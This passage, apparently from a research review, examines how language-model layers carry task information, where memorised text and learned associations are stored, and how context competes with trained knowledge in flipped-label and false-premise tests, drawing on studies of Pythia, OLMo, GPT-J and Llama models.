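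The next-token model showed the familiar shift from information about the current token to information about the next one. In the model that filled in blanks, information about the current token fell at first but came back in the top two layers, where the model has to output that token. The translation encoder, which doesn't output a token directly, lost much less of this information.

All three models learned from the same English text, so they had the same word counts available, but their upper layers kept different information, matching what each model had to produce. These were small models from 2019, and the mutual information was about which token was present, not about a task such as judging sentiment.

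It also suggests an easy test. The end of an ordinary film review gives little indication of the next word, so keeping the sentiment in the upper layers would be of little use there. If we add "Overall, the reviewer's opinion was", the next word depends on the sentiment, and the upper layers should represent the sentiment well. Under corpus drift, they would represent it poorly in both cases. Gupta and colleagues' prompts are already of the second kind, since the label comes next and the model selects it in the upper layers.

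### Removing features that the model has used

A model might also delete information after using it. Lad and colleagues divide a model's work into four overlapping stages. Early layers first combine tokens into words and names. The model then builds features of the text, such as its sentiment or the facts it concerns. From about halfway through the layers, it converts these features into predictions, which it sharpens in the last few layers.

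Their evidence for the last two stages comes partly from counting two types of MLP neuron. Prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a small group of tokens, appear around the middle of the model and are most common at about 85% of the depth. Suppression neurons, which strongly lower the logits of a small group, are most common in the final layers.

Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete features, rule out unsuitable tokens or adjust the model's confidence. Only deleting features would reduce task information. A neuron can change a logit without removing the evidence behind it, as with the late adjustments for token frequency. They identified the neurons by their effect on logits, so we can't tell from the count alone how many of them erase anything. A better test would be to switch the neurons off and see whether a probe on the last layer could read the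 feature again.

In the same work, Lad and colleagues tested how much each layer matters. They deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then ran the altered models on a million tokens of text. For most layers, the altered model kept 72–95% of the original's top predictions without retraining.

Removing or moving the first layer severely damaged all the models. Swapping the last two layers was almost as damaging in Pythia and made its next-token predictions very uncertain, whereas GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. If the last layers only replaced a good answer with common words, disrupting them should have recovered the good answer, but in Pythia it did not.

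The robustness of the other layers suggests that neighbouring layers do overlapping work. If that work includes removing features, deleting one layer would not restore many of them. The 72–95% range comes from ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, so a model could keep most of its predictions and still fail on harder questions.

### When distances hide the information

Geometry could explain why embeddings get worse at grouping and ranking texts in the upper layers, while trained classifiers often don't get worse. Grouping and ranking usually depend on the distances or angles between embeddings, which are affected by every direction in which the embeddings vary, including those irrelevant to the task. A classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant directions.

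Suppose each text's hidden state has only two numbers. The first is large and irrelevant to the task, and the second is 1 if the topic is sport and −1 if it is cooking.

| Text | Irrelevant number | Topic number |
|---|---|---|
| A (sport) | 2 | 1 |
| B (sport) | 6 | 1 |
| C (cooking) | 3 | −1 |
| D (cooking) | 9 | −1 |

The distance from A to B is 4, but the distance from A to C is only √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2, so the nearest neighbour of A, a text about sport, is C, a text about cooking. A classifier that used only the second number would still get all four texts right. If we divide each column by its standard deviation (2.7 for the first and 1 for the second), the distance from A to B becomes about 1.5 and the distance from A to C about 2.0. A's nearest neighbour is now B, the other text about sport, although we have added no information.

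Real hidden states can have this problem in several forms. A few dimensions may have much larger values than the rest. The states may also be anisotropic, meaning they all point in similar directions, often because they share a component that mean-centring removes.

A third possibility is that later layers add larger vectors. Lad and colleagues found that the length of the vector each MLP adds grew with depth and peaked in the final layers of all 11 models they examined. Suppose a feature contributes a component of length 1 to a state of length 10, and later layers increase the state's length to 100 without changing that component. The feature is still there, but after normalisation its component is a tenth as large as before.

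All three effects are consistent with the gap between Skean and colleagues' results and those of Cheng and colleagues. But the two studies also used different tasks and mostly different models, and some of Skean and colleagues' tasks were classification tasks too, so geometry probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A fair comparison would use the same texts, rescale every layer's states in the same way, and score those states both by distance and with a trained classifier.

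### Hard-to-read information and control tasks

The last explanation depends on what we mean by information. A layer computes its output entirely from the output of the layer below, so across all token positions together, it can't contain more information about the text than that layer does. Voita and colleagues also note that a single position can regain information about a token from other tokens, but a layer as a whole can't.

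When a classifier's accuracy rises from the early layers to the middle ones, the model has moved information about the text between positions or made it easier to read, without adding any. Accuracy could fall in the upper layers because the model has moved that information away from the position the classifier reads or made it harder to read.

For example, suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and the task is to say whether they are equal. No linear probe can do this reliably, because no weighted sum of a and b separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. If a middle layer computes the product a × b and writes it to a separate direction, a linear probe succeeds. If a later layer cancels the product but keeps a and b, the linear probe fails again, although a probe that can multiply a and b would still get every case right.

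Cheng and colleagues used small non-linear probes for grammar and meaning, and linear probes for film reviews and toxic comments. Accuracy stayed roughly level in the upper layers with both kinds of probe, so they found no large loss of task information near the output on these tasks.

More flexible probes have a different weakness, because they may learn the task themselves instead of finding the answer in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In a control task, researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "apple" might always be 1 and "church" always 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

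The made-up results below show why this matters for statement 3.

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Upper layer | 84% | 55% | 29 points |

The drop in accuracy at the upper layer does not by itself show that task information was lost, because accuracy on the control task fell further. Upper layers hold less information about the current word, which makes it harder for a probe to recognise words from its training data. The probe on the middle layer may have done better partly by recognising such words. Any task that a probe can partly solve by memorising words will therefore tend to seem harder near the output.

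Another way to prevent this is to choose test items on which memorised words give the wrong answer. In one of Bogdan's experiments, classifiers predicted whether an animal would eat a particular food. They were trained on plant-eaters and tested on meat-eaters, or the other way round. A classifier that had learned to associate "leaf" with "yes" because deer eat leaves would be wrong about a lion. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy still peaked at around layer 10 of 28. Memorised foods can't explain that peak, but the hidden states came from the short text itself, where nothing required the model to output what the animal eats.

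## Finding where memorised text and learned associations are stored

Statement 4 is that the upper layers hold memorised training text. If so, damaging them should harm recitation more than it harms other abilities, and more than the same damage to lower layers would. Researchers have placed memorised text near the bottom of the model, near the top, and throughout. They disagree partly because they define memorisation differently and partly because they measure different steps of the process.

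### Recall, guessing and association

A model can produce the right continuation of a training text in several ways. It may recall the text, as when it recites a paragraph of a software licence. It may guess, as when it continues the count in a numbered list. Or it may follow an association between words, as when "Australia" makes "Sydney" more likely. Only recall depends on the model having seen that text or a copy of it.

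Counterfactual memorisation separates recall from the rest. For a training text x, it is

mem(x) = E[ M(x) | x in the training data ] − E[ M(x) | x not in the training data ]

Here M(x) is a model's performance on x, such as the share of tokens it gets right, and E is an average over many models, each trained on a different random sample of the corpus. The table shows made-up results.

| Item removed from the training data | M(x) with the item | M(x) without it | Memorisation |
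|---|---|---|---|
| A random serial number | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| A numbered list | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| One of 1,000 copies of a licence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| One document that mentions Sydney and Australia | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Deleting only one of the licence's 1,000 near copies changes nothing, so the model seems not to have memorised the licence. Deleting all 1,000 might lower the score to 0.15 and raise the difference to 0.84. The link between Sydney and Australia has no such set of copies, and deleting every text that supports it would also remove much of the geography the model learned.

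Training many large models just to compare them takes a lot of compute, so studies of where text is stored mostly use a simpler test. They count a text as extractable if the model, given the first part (often 32 tokens) and always picking its top-ranked token, reproduces the next part exactly. This test doesn't distinguish a memorised serial number from a numbered list, which a model can continue without having memorised it. Experiments with invented facts or random labels avoid the problem, because we know in advance that a model not trained on them could do no better than chance.

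### Storing, retrieving and outputting a text

Even true recall involves several steps, which can happen in different layers. Suppose a model with 32 layers has memorised the opening of a speech, "Four score and seven years ago". At the token "score", the MLP in layer 4 detects "four score" and adds a vector that identifies the speech. In layer 12, an attention head copies this vector to the position of "seven". In layer 28, another MLP turns it into a high logit for "years".

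Switching off any one of these components stops the model from completing the phrase. A lens would first show "years" at layer 28. But if the head in layer 12 and the MLP in layer 28 do the same job for many other texts, only the weights in layer 4 are specific to this speech. Each method of looking for memorised text therefore measures something slightly different.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
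|---|---|---|
| Tracking how a text changes the weights in training | Where the model learns the text | Whether the finished model needs those weights |
| Reading a prediction from each layer | Where the next token becomes readable | Where the information came from |
| Training a classifier on attention weights | Which attention patterns accompany recall | Whether they cause it, and what the MLPs do |
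| Switching off a component | Whether recall needs the component | Whether it stores the text or passes it on |
| Resetting weights to their values before the training | Which of the learned changes matter | Whether other training would have put them elsewhere |

### Learning concentrated in the lower layers

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, tracked changes in the weights of Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their method calculates how much a training update changes the loss on a text. If g is the gradient of that loss, averaged over the update, and u is the vector that the update subtracts from the weights, then

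change in loss = −g · u = −‖g‖ ‖u‖ cos(g, u)

The three factors are how sensitive the text's loss is to changes in the weights, how large the update is, and how well the two line up. Since a dot product is a sum over weights, we can also split it by layer. Suppose a model has one weight in each of two layers, with g = (3, 1) and u = (0.2, −0.1). The first layer contributes −0.6 and the second +0.1, so the loss falls by 0.5, and only the first layer's update lowered it.

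Eichin and colleagues compared 64 extractable sequences with 64 that the finished model could not reproduce. Half of each group had occurred more than five times in the training data. They left out code and sequences with repeating patterns, which removed many of the sequences that are easy to guess. Pythia's developers saved the model at many points in training but not the internal state of the optimiser, so the team could not replay the real updates and instead calculated the update that each sequence would have caused at each saved point.

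In Pythia 1B, the cosine between a sequence's gradient and its own update was between 0.3 and 0.4 for memorised sequences with many copies, about 0.25 for memorised sequences with few copies, and 0.18 for the others. This alignment was strongest in the lower layers, where the loss on memorised sequences was also most sensitive to changes. The MLPs showed the most alignment of any component type for memorised text, about twice as much as they showed for the comparison sequences.

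Updates from the rest of the training data also tended to undo what the model had learned about the frequently repeated sequences, mostly in the lower layers (0 to 3). This could explain why those sequences needed so many repetitions. Rarer memorised sequences were affected much less.

Eichin and colleagues set the most influential weights to zero, excluding the embeddings, to check whether the finished model relies on the weights that had learned the most. Zeroing a tiny fraction of Pythia 1B's weights stopped nearly all the recitation, while the loss on the comparison sequences changed little. Most of these weights were in attention blocks, even though the MLPs had shown the strongest learning. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head could be enough to stop the recitation.

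The speech example suggests how both results could be true. Many MLP weights could each store a little about particular texts, while one attention head retrieves information for all of them. Deleting the head would then stop more recitation than deleting any small group of MLP weights. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it shows that the part of a model that learns most about a text can differ from the part where damage best stops recitation.

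### The late jump in probability is not special to memorised text

The logit lens seems to give the opposite result. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, applied it to six families of models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo and the code model StarCoder. The probability of a memorised token rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones.

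The probability of tokens in unmemorised text also jumped at about the same depth, so the jump seems to belong to the general process of producing an output. Someone who plotted only memorised text would easily mistake it for the upper layers supplying that text. Memorised tokens did reach higher probabilities than unmemorised ones in the later layers, often by more than 0.5. We would expect this gap wherever the text was stored, because the researchers had selected sequences that the model predicts correctly.

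They also added random noise to the hidden states at the first layer. Later layers partly corrected the noise, in that their attention became more like that of the undisturbed model, but less so for memorised sequences. Exact recall therefore seems to depend on details already present in the model's lower layers.

Chen and colleagues then replaced one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and compared the output with the memorised text. Some heads scored as important for many types of text, from code to ordinary prose. In Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B, most of these shared heads were in the early to middle layers, although OLMo2 also had some higher up. The paper's formula for a head's importance counts the tokens that stay the same, but its text treats a high score as a sign of importance, so one of them is presumably wrong. A larger problem is that they scored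 the heads only on memorised sequences, so a head that the model needs to process any text would also rank as important for memorisation.

### Guesses and recall use different attention patterns

The lowest and highest layers may both matter, but for different texts. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, looked for distinct kinds of memorisation in the attention weights of Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. Each layer's attention over a 64-token sequence forms a 64-by-64 grid, which resembles a small image. They trained image-recognition networks to identify from these grids what kind of sequence the model was processing.

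They tried 54 ways of sorting the sequences. An older scheme, which separates memorised texts partly by how many copies the training data contained, scored only 64.7% F1 on its worst class. F1 combines how many members of a class the network finds with how often it is right when it assigns a sequence to that class. The best scheme scored at least 89% on each of its three classes, which were unmemorised text, "guess", in which the first half of the sequence largely determines the second, and "recall", which covers all other memorised text. This scheme did not use the number of copies, which affects how easily a model memorises a text but seems to have no distinct effect on the attention.

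They then worked out which layers' attention the networks relied on. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, guesses depended most on the lower layers, especially layer 6. Attention there linked the second half of a sequence to similar phrases in the first half. Recall depended most on the upper layers, especially the last one, where each token attended mainly to the few tokens just before it. For unmemorised text, the middle layers mattered more.

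The result for guesses follows partly from the definition of the "guess" class, which contains sequences whose second half overlaps with the first, and attention between repeated phrases is easy to see in the grid. The result for recall is more informative, but it doesn't place the text in the upper layers. Dentan and colleagues cite work by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) in which phrases near the start of a memorised text trigger information in the lower layers about some of the later tokens, and the model then fills in the rest with its ordinary knowledge of language. On this account, the short-range attention near the output fills in those remaining tokens.

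The same distinction helps interpret an older finding by Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), who linked the memorisation of whole paragraphs to one attention head in the lower layers of a small GPT-Neo model. Dentan and colleagues examined the passages from that study and found that 54% were code, whose strict syntax makes the continuation easier to guess.

### Late interventions that stop recitation

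Attention grids show only what accompanies recall, so we need interventions to find out what recall depends on. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled the attention in one block at a time by making each token attend only to itself. They chose this over setting the attention output to zero, which is simpler but tends to make the model produce gibberish. They tested two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, ranging from 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, on 15,000 memorised sequences for each family.

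In GPT-Neo 1.3B, disabling attention in many of the blocks, especially the last quarter, greatly reduced recitation but barely affected scores on general benchmarks. Disabling it in earlier blocks lowered benchmark scores more. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper blocks is mainly responsible for memorisation.

Statement 4 predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because verbatim recall is a very demanding test. Suppose an intervention lowers the chance of getting each token right from 99.9% to 95%. The chance of getting 50 in a row right then falls from 95% to about 8%, while scores on a multiple-choice benchmark may hardly change. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens position by position, so dropping one word can misalign all the text that follows.

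Their mathematics fits this alternative. They derive upper limits on how far the intervention can change the hidden state, and these limits can grow as the change passes through later layers. An early intervention may therefore disrupt all of the model's output, while a late one may disrupt it just enough to spoil an exact copy. To tell fragility from storage, we could test whether the altered model can still produce equally long texts that are predictable without memorisation, such as a sequence of consecutive numbers.

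Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a more selective intervention. They split the weight matrices of late MLPs into simple components, as LASER does, but ranked the components by curvature instead of strength. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when we change a component. A component's average curvature is approximately

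curvature = λ · μ

where μ is the average squared activation along its input direction and λ is the average squared gradient along its output direction. They measured both over about 20 million tokens.

Averaging curvature across texts separates shared components from specialised ones. A component that helps with all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 on each, has an average of 1. If another component has a curvature of 100 on a single memorised text but does nothing for the rest, its average is only 0.1. Deleting the components with the lowest averages should therefore remove specialised ones first, without anyone having to identify the memorised texts.

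Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept only the highest-curvature components, which together made up 60% of the total. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages from the training corpus, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on historical quotations. Only 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotations were still at least three-quarters correct, so most of the failures involved more than a word or two. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on each type of task.

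| Type of task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

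This is good evidence that late MLPs contain weights that are necessary for recitation but not for logical reasoning. It is weaker evidence about where most of the memorised text is stored. Merullo and colleagues chose these layers by trying early, middle and late ones and looking for the best balance between stopping recitation and preserving performance. Editing lower layers might remove as much memorised text but do more damage to the model's other abilities, in which case those layers would not have been chosen. Merullo and colleagues also think that memorisation is probably spread widely through the model.

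The edit also gives evidence on whether memorised text and corpus statistics share the same weights. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 types of fact, ordered by how often the two names in each fact occur together in text. Accuracy fell by as much as 78% on the rarest types, such as the chief executives of companies, but barely changed on common ones, such as the largest city in a country. If the deleted weights had mainly held frequent associations, we would expect the common facts to lose the most accuracy. The ordering is only approximate because it came from an older OLMo model with different training data.

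LASER had nearly the opposite effect, with its largest gains on facts that seldom occurred in GPT-J's training data. The two methods delete different components from different models, and a component can be weak without having low curvature. Still, their results together are a reason not to assume that whatever a late-layer edit removes is noise, since some of it interferes with recalling rare facts and some of it is needed to recall them.

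### A wrong answer memorised on top of a right one

The clearest case of memorisation in the upper layers comes from very small models. *Reason to Rote* trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. A model can reproduce these wrong answers only by memorising them, so testing for them comes close to measuring counterfactual memorisation without training extra models.

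By step 4,000 of training, the model gave the correct sum for nearly all of the corrupted problems, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to give the wrong answers it had been trained on. The researchers then applied the logit lens to the first digit of the fully trained model's answers. One layer below the top, the lens showed the correct digit for about 50% of the corrupted problems and the memorised digit for about 10%. At the top layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

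They also found out how the model made the switch. For the problem 3536 + 4028, the training data gave the wrong answer, 6108 instead of 7564. One neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before the model memorised that answer to 0.18 afterwards, while its activity on other problems kept the same broad pattern. When the researchers restored the higher-layer MLP neurons' activations from before memorisation, the model largely lost the memorised answers but still solved new problems. Doing the same in the lower layers had less effect.

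This result passes both parts of the test for statement 4, because the intervention damaged memorised items more than new ones and worked best in the higher layers. It also matches the broader pattern in which the middle layers have a good answer that is lost near the output. But the information that displaces the right answer is a small exception for one problem, which is very different from a word frequency.

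Recalling the memorised answers also depended on computation in lower layers. In a second task, an eight-layer model learned to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers in the training data. The model must first identify the mentor to answer correctly, though in principle it could repeat a memorised wrong answer without doing so. When the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the hidden state, the model also became worse at recalling the wrong answers, especially when they erased it at layer 2.

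### Why memorised text turns up at several depths

Dentan and colleagues attribute the difference between the low and high results to the kind of text, which probably explains some of it. Code and other strictly structured text made up 74% of the memorised sequences that Chen and colleagues collected for Pythia 12B, but only 44% of those for OLMo3 32B. Studies with different shares of such text will measure different mixtures of guessing and recall.

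However, this cannot explain the results from Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code and repeating patterns and still found most of the learning in the lower layers. The distinction between storing text and outputting it explains those results better. A model could learn to recognise a passage mainly in its lower MLPs and still need the upper layers to pick the exact words. Most of the learning would then appear in the lower layers, but damaging the upper layers would still stop the model from reciting the passage.

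Researchers have also examined different components. Dentan et al. and Menta et al. looked only at attention, and Merullo et al. edited only MLPs. None of these results rules out an important role for the components that the study did not examine.

The upper layers of large models therefore help to recite text memorised word for word, but nobody has shown that most of it is stored there. The results with random labels are stronger evidence for storage near the top, but those models had only four or eight layers, and the memorised answers contradicted a rule the model had already learned. A famous quotation usually doesn't contradict a learned rule, so there may be no reason for a model to recall it only in the last layers.

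### Associations in the middle layers, usable facts lower down

Learned associations need a separate test, because a model can associate names with each other without being able to reproduce any particular text. The experiment with invented countries and cities provides one. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models answered questions, and they also located the weight changes behind the answers.

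The plain statements named a country and its capital together. An indirect passage might give each of four cities a colour, with green for Copperton, and then state that the capital of Andoria is the green city. The colours and the other three cities changed from passage to passage, so the model had to use the colour in each passage to connect the country to its capital. Other indirect passages were multiple-choice questions whose answer was only a letter.

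Both kinds of training produced perfect scores on simple questions in LLaMA 3 8B, but the scores on harder questions differed widely.

| Question | After plain statements | After indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed ("Which city is famous for its lion?") | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison (which of two cities' animals runs faster) | 65.0% | 84.0% |

The multiple-choice scores can't be compared fairly, because some of the indirect passages were multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues warn in an appendix that a near-perfect score after such training is meaningless. The other two tests don't have this problem. On the comparison test, guessing between the two cities would give about 50%, so the model trained on plain statements did only a little better than chance.

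To find the weights responsible, they reset the fine-tuned layers to their original values one after another, once from the first layer up and once from the last layer down. If resetting the top 12 layers of a model leaves its accuracy unchanged but resetting a few more ruins it, the important changes must lie in those few. Resetting a layer preserves everything it learned in pretraining, including its general role in turning a hidden state into words, so this method comes closer than switching off whole layers to showing where the new knowledge is stored.

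After training on plain statements, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. Those changes had no effect on questions that required reasoning, where the model's limited accuracy depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers. After training on indirect passages, accuracy on both kinds of question depended on changes in the lowest third.

In this experiment, co-occurrence was stored above the usable facts, as the general claim about depth would suggest, but in the middle layers, not the upper ones. Other corpus statistics can be stored even lower, such as in the bigram subnetworks concentrated in the first layer. Co-occurrence and usable facts both count as memorised in the counterfactual sense, because no model could name the capital of Andoria without this training. A memorised fact can therefore be either a bare association or something the model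 can reason with, and the counterfactual score on the simple question would be the same.

Zhang and colleagues used the difference in location to improve training. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on the plain statements, reset everything above layer 10, and trained it on the same statements again. They reasoned that the associations had already reduced the loss as far as possible, so no training signal remained for learning the facts properly, and that removing the associations would raise the loss and allow the lower layers to learn more.

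Accuracy on questions that chain two facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. The method also raised accuracy on chained questions about real facts recently added to Wikipedia, from 61.3% to 66.2%. Rewriting these facts as indirect passages brought it to 74.6%.

Even if usable facts belong in the lower layers, training only those layers from the start did not help. With the upper two-thirds frozen, accuracy on the chained questions about invented facts was 40.5%, about the same as after ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues think the model learned the co-occurrences in the lower layers because no others could change. The middle layers are therefore where associations end up when all of a pretrained model's weights are trained on a small set of plain statements. Pretraining, which builds every layer at once from far more varied text, could distribute them differently.

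## Setting the context against what the model learned in training

A conflict test checks whether a learned association decides a model's answer, which can't be inferred from where the model stores that association. Researchers write prompts where the context requires one answer and the model's training favours another, then check which answer ranks higher at each layer. If upper layers fall back on learned associations, the context's answer should rank higher in the middle layers and drop below the learned answer near the output.

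In some published tests, late layers favour what the model learned in training, while in others they favour the prompt, even when the prompt is wrong.

### Reading a layer curve

A common version of the test flips the labels in a list of worked examples, as in this made-up prompt: "Review: a wonderful film. Label: Negative. Review: a dull mess. Label: Positive. Review: a charming comedy. Label:"

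The examples imply that good reviews get the label "Negative", so the context requires "Negative" here. The learned association between words like "charming" and praise favours "Positive". With a lens, we can read the logits of both labels at each layer ℓ and calculate

gap(ℓ) = logit(Negative) − logit(Positive)

The table shows made-up gaps for a 32-layer model. The context's answer leads wherever the gap is above zero. The first column is a control in which the worked examples have their true labels.

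| Layer | True labels | Flipped labels, context wins late | Flipped labels, association wins late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 16 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 1.4 |
| 24 | −2.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 32 | −3.5 | 2.0 | −1.1 |

In the second column, the curve stays close to the control until layer 16, so the flipped labels have had little effect by then. They change the prediction between layers 16 and 24. The third column shows what a fallback on learned associations would look like.

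A layer can push towards one answer while another is still ahead. In the third column, the gap falls from 1.4 to 0.3 between layers 16 and 24, so those layers push towards the association even though the context's answer still leads.

### Models that switch during training

The largest recent set of flipped-label results comes from Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They flipped the labels of eight sentiment and topic datasets and tested many saved versions of two model families, OLMo3 and Apertus. Most prompts contained 64 worked examples. For each test item, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible labels.

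The models repeatedly switched between following the flipped labels in the prompt and giving the label they had learned to associate with the text, even after trillions of tokens of training. On long film reviews from IMDB, the small OLMo3 models consistently gave the learned label, while the large ones often followed the flipped labels.

A related test shows how abrupt the changes can be. Each prompt contains simple worked sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved sum whose answer breaks the sequence. OLMo3-32B solved 81% of these final sums after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining, so general instability doesn't explain the swings. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow computations compete for limited capacity, and that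 recent training data determines which prevails.

These tests measure answer probabilities only at the output, so they can't show whether the switch happens in the upper layers. They still affect how we should read the layer studies below, because most of those studies use only the final version of each model, and a version saved 20 billion tokens earlier might have given a different curve.

### Late attention heads that copy wrong labels

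Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had already run flipped-label tests layer by layer. They used the logit lens on 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 2, and gave most of them up to 40 worked examples from each of 14 datasets. They counted the text's true label as correct, whereas Wen and colleagues counted the flipped label as correct, so the same output is a failure in one study and a success in the other.

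In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the worked examples had true or flipped labels. Accuracy in the two conditions then diverged sharply, at about layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J. Above that point, accuracy tended to keep rising with true labels and fell with flipped ones. On 13 of the 14 datasets, GPT-J's prediction after 16 layers was more accurate than its final output.

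A model could also lose accuracy by guessing. To check this, Halawi and colleagues looked at the nine datasets with more than two labels. As they added worked examples, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples implied, so it was following the prompt.

They then switched off parts of the upper layers. The table gives the accuracy with flipped labels, in percent, averaged over the 14 datasets.

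| Model | Full model | Without late attention | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

In GPT-J, late attention accounts for nearly all of the damage. The effect is weaker in GPT-2 XL and undetectable in GPT-NeoX, given standard errors of about 1.5 points.

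The team also identified five heads in GPT-J that attended to the labels of earlier examples of the same class. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and flipped labels. The team chose the heads using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, so the result is unlikely to come from picking heads that happened to work on these datasets.

On these prompts, information about the true sentiment does lose influence near the output, much as statement 3 predicts. But the labels in the prompt displace it, and they are the opposite of what the training corpus would favour. With true labels, removing the late layers changed average accuracy by less than two points in all three models, so those layers were not causing a general loss of accuracy.

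### One false sentence against a known fact

Flipped labels require the model to apply a rule to a new text. A simpler test is to include one false sentence in the prompt that contradicts a fact the model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and tracked "Google" and "Apple" through the layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B with the logit lens.

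In GPT-2 small, both logits rose with depth, from below 1 to around 15. The logit for the false answer, such as "Google", was the higher of the two after about the fifth of 12 layers, and the model preferred the false answer on 96% of prompts. Pythia also preferred it on about 70% of prompts.

A few late components pushed towards the fact instead. Two heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 small supplied about 70% of the attention that favoured the fact. They did so by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit, without specifically raising "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. So a late layer can move a prediction towards what the model learned in training just by suppressing a word from the prompt.

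Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. When Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues filtered the prompts correctly, the main results held, and strengthening the same two heads raised the factual share from 5% to 46%.

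They also found that more than half of the GPT-2 prompts concerned cars or computers. For most of these, the correct answer was the maker of a product such as the "Honda Aviator", whose name contains the answer. Apparent recall from training may therefore be partly copying from elsewhere in the prompt. Strengthening the two heads produced a majority of factual answers only for cars, computers and telecoms.

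Changing the wording had an even larger effect. Dotsinski and colleagues kept the false sentence but replaced its repetition with the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". In GPT-2 small, the factual share rose from 5% to almost 50%. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but such a large difference suggests the original format mostly measured how readily the model finishes a sentence it has just read.

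Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model tested, also favoured the false answer, but its heads were much less specialised. Switching off the head that most favoured false answers, or strengthening two that favoured facts, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. About half of the final logit of both answers appeared in the very last layer. That layer could really contribute this much, or the logit lens could be failing to decode the layers before it.

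### Capitals, and heads in a different order

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told Pythia-1.4B, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They paired every country with the capitals of other countries, which gave 62,992 prompts. The model answered with the true capital 43% of the time and the false one from the prompt 26%.

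In each model, one attention head most favoured the true capital and one most favoured the city in the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the head for the true capital was in layer 15 and the head for the prompt's city was in layer 19. In Pythia-2.8B, both were in layer 17. In GPT-2 XL, the head for the true capital was in layer 35 and the other was in layer 25. These heads don't support a general rule that stored knowledge enters above or below information from the prompt.

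Reversing and weakening the output of the first head in Pythia-1.4B raised the share of false capitals to 86% and cut the share of true ones to 4%. The effect did not extend to facts on other subjects. The head's weights mostly promote place names, so the head seems to supply geography rather than true statements in general.

### Late MLPs and a retrieved document

The best-known evidence for the opposite pattern comes from work on retrieval, in which software finds a relevant document and adds it to the prompt. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama2-7B-chat responses that contradicted an accurate document or added claims it didn't support.

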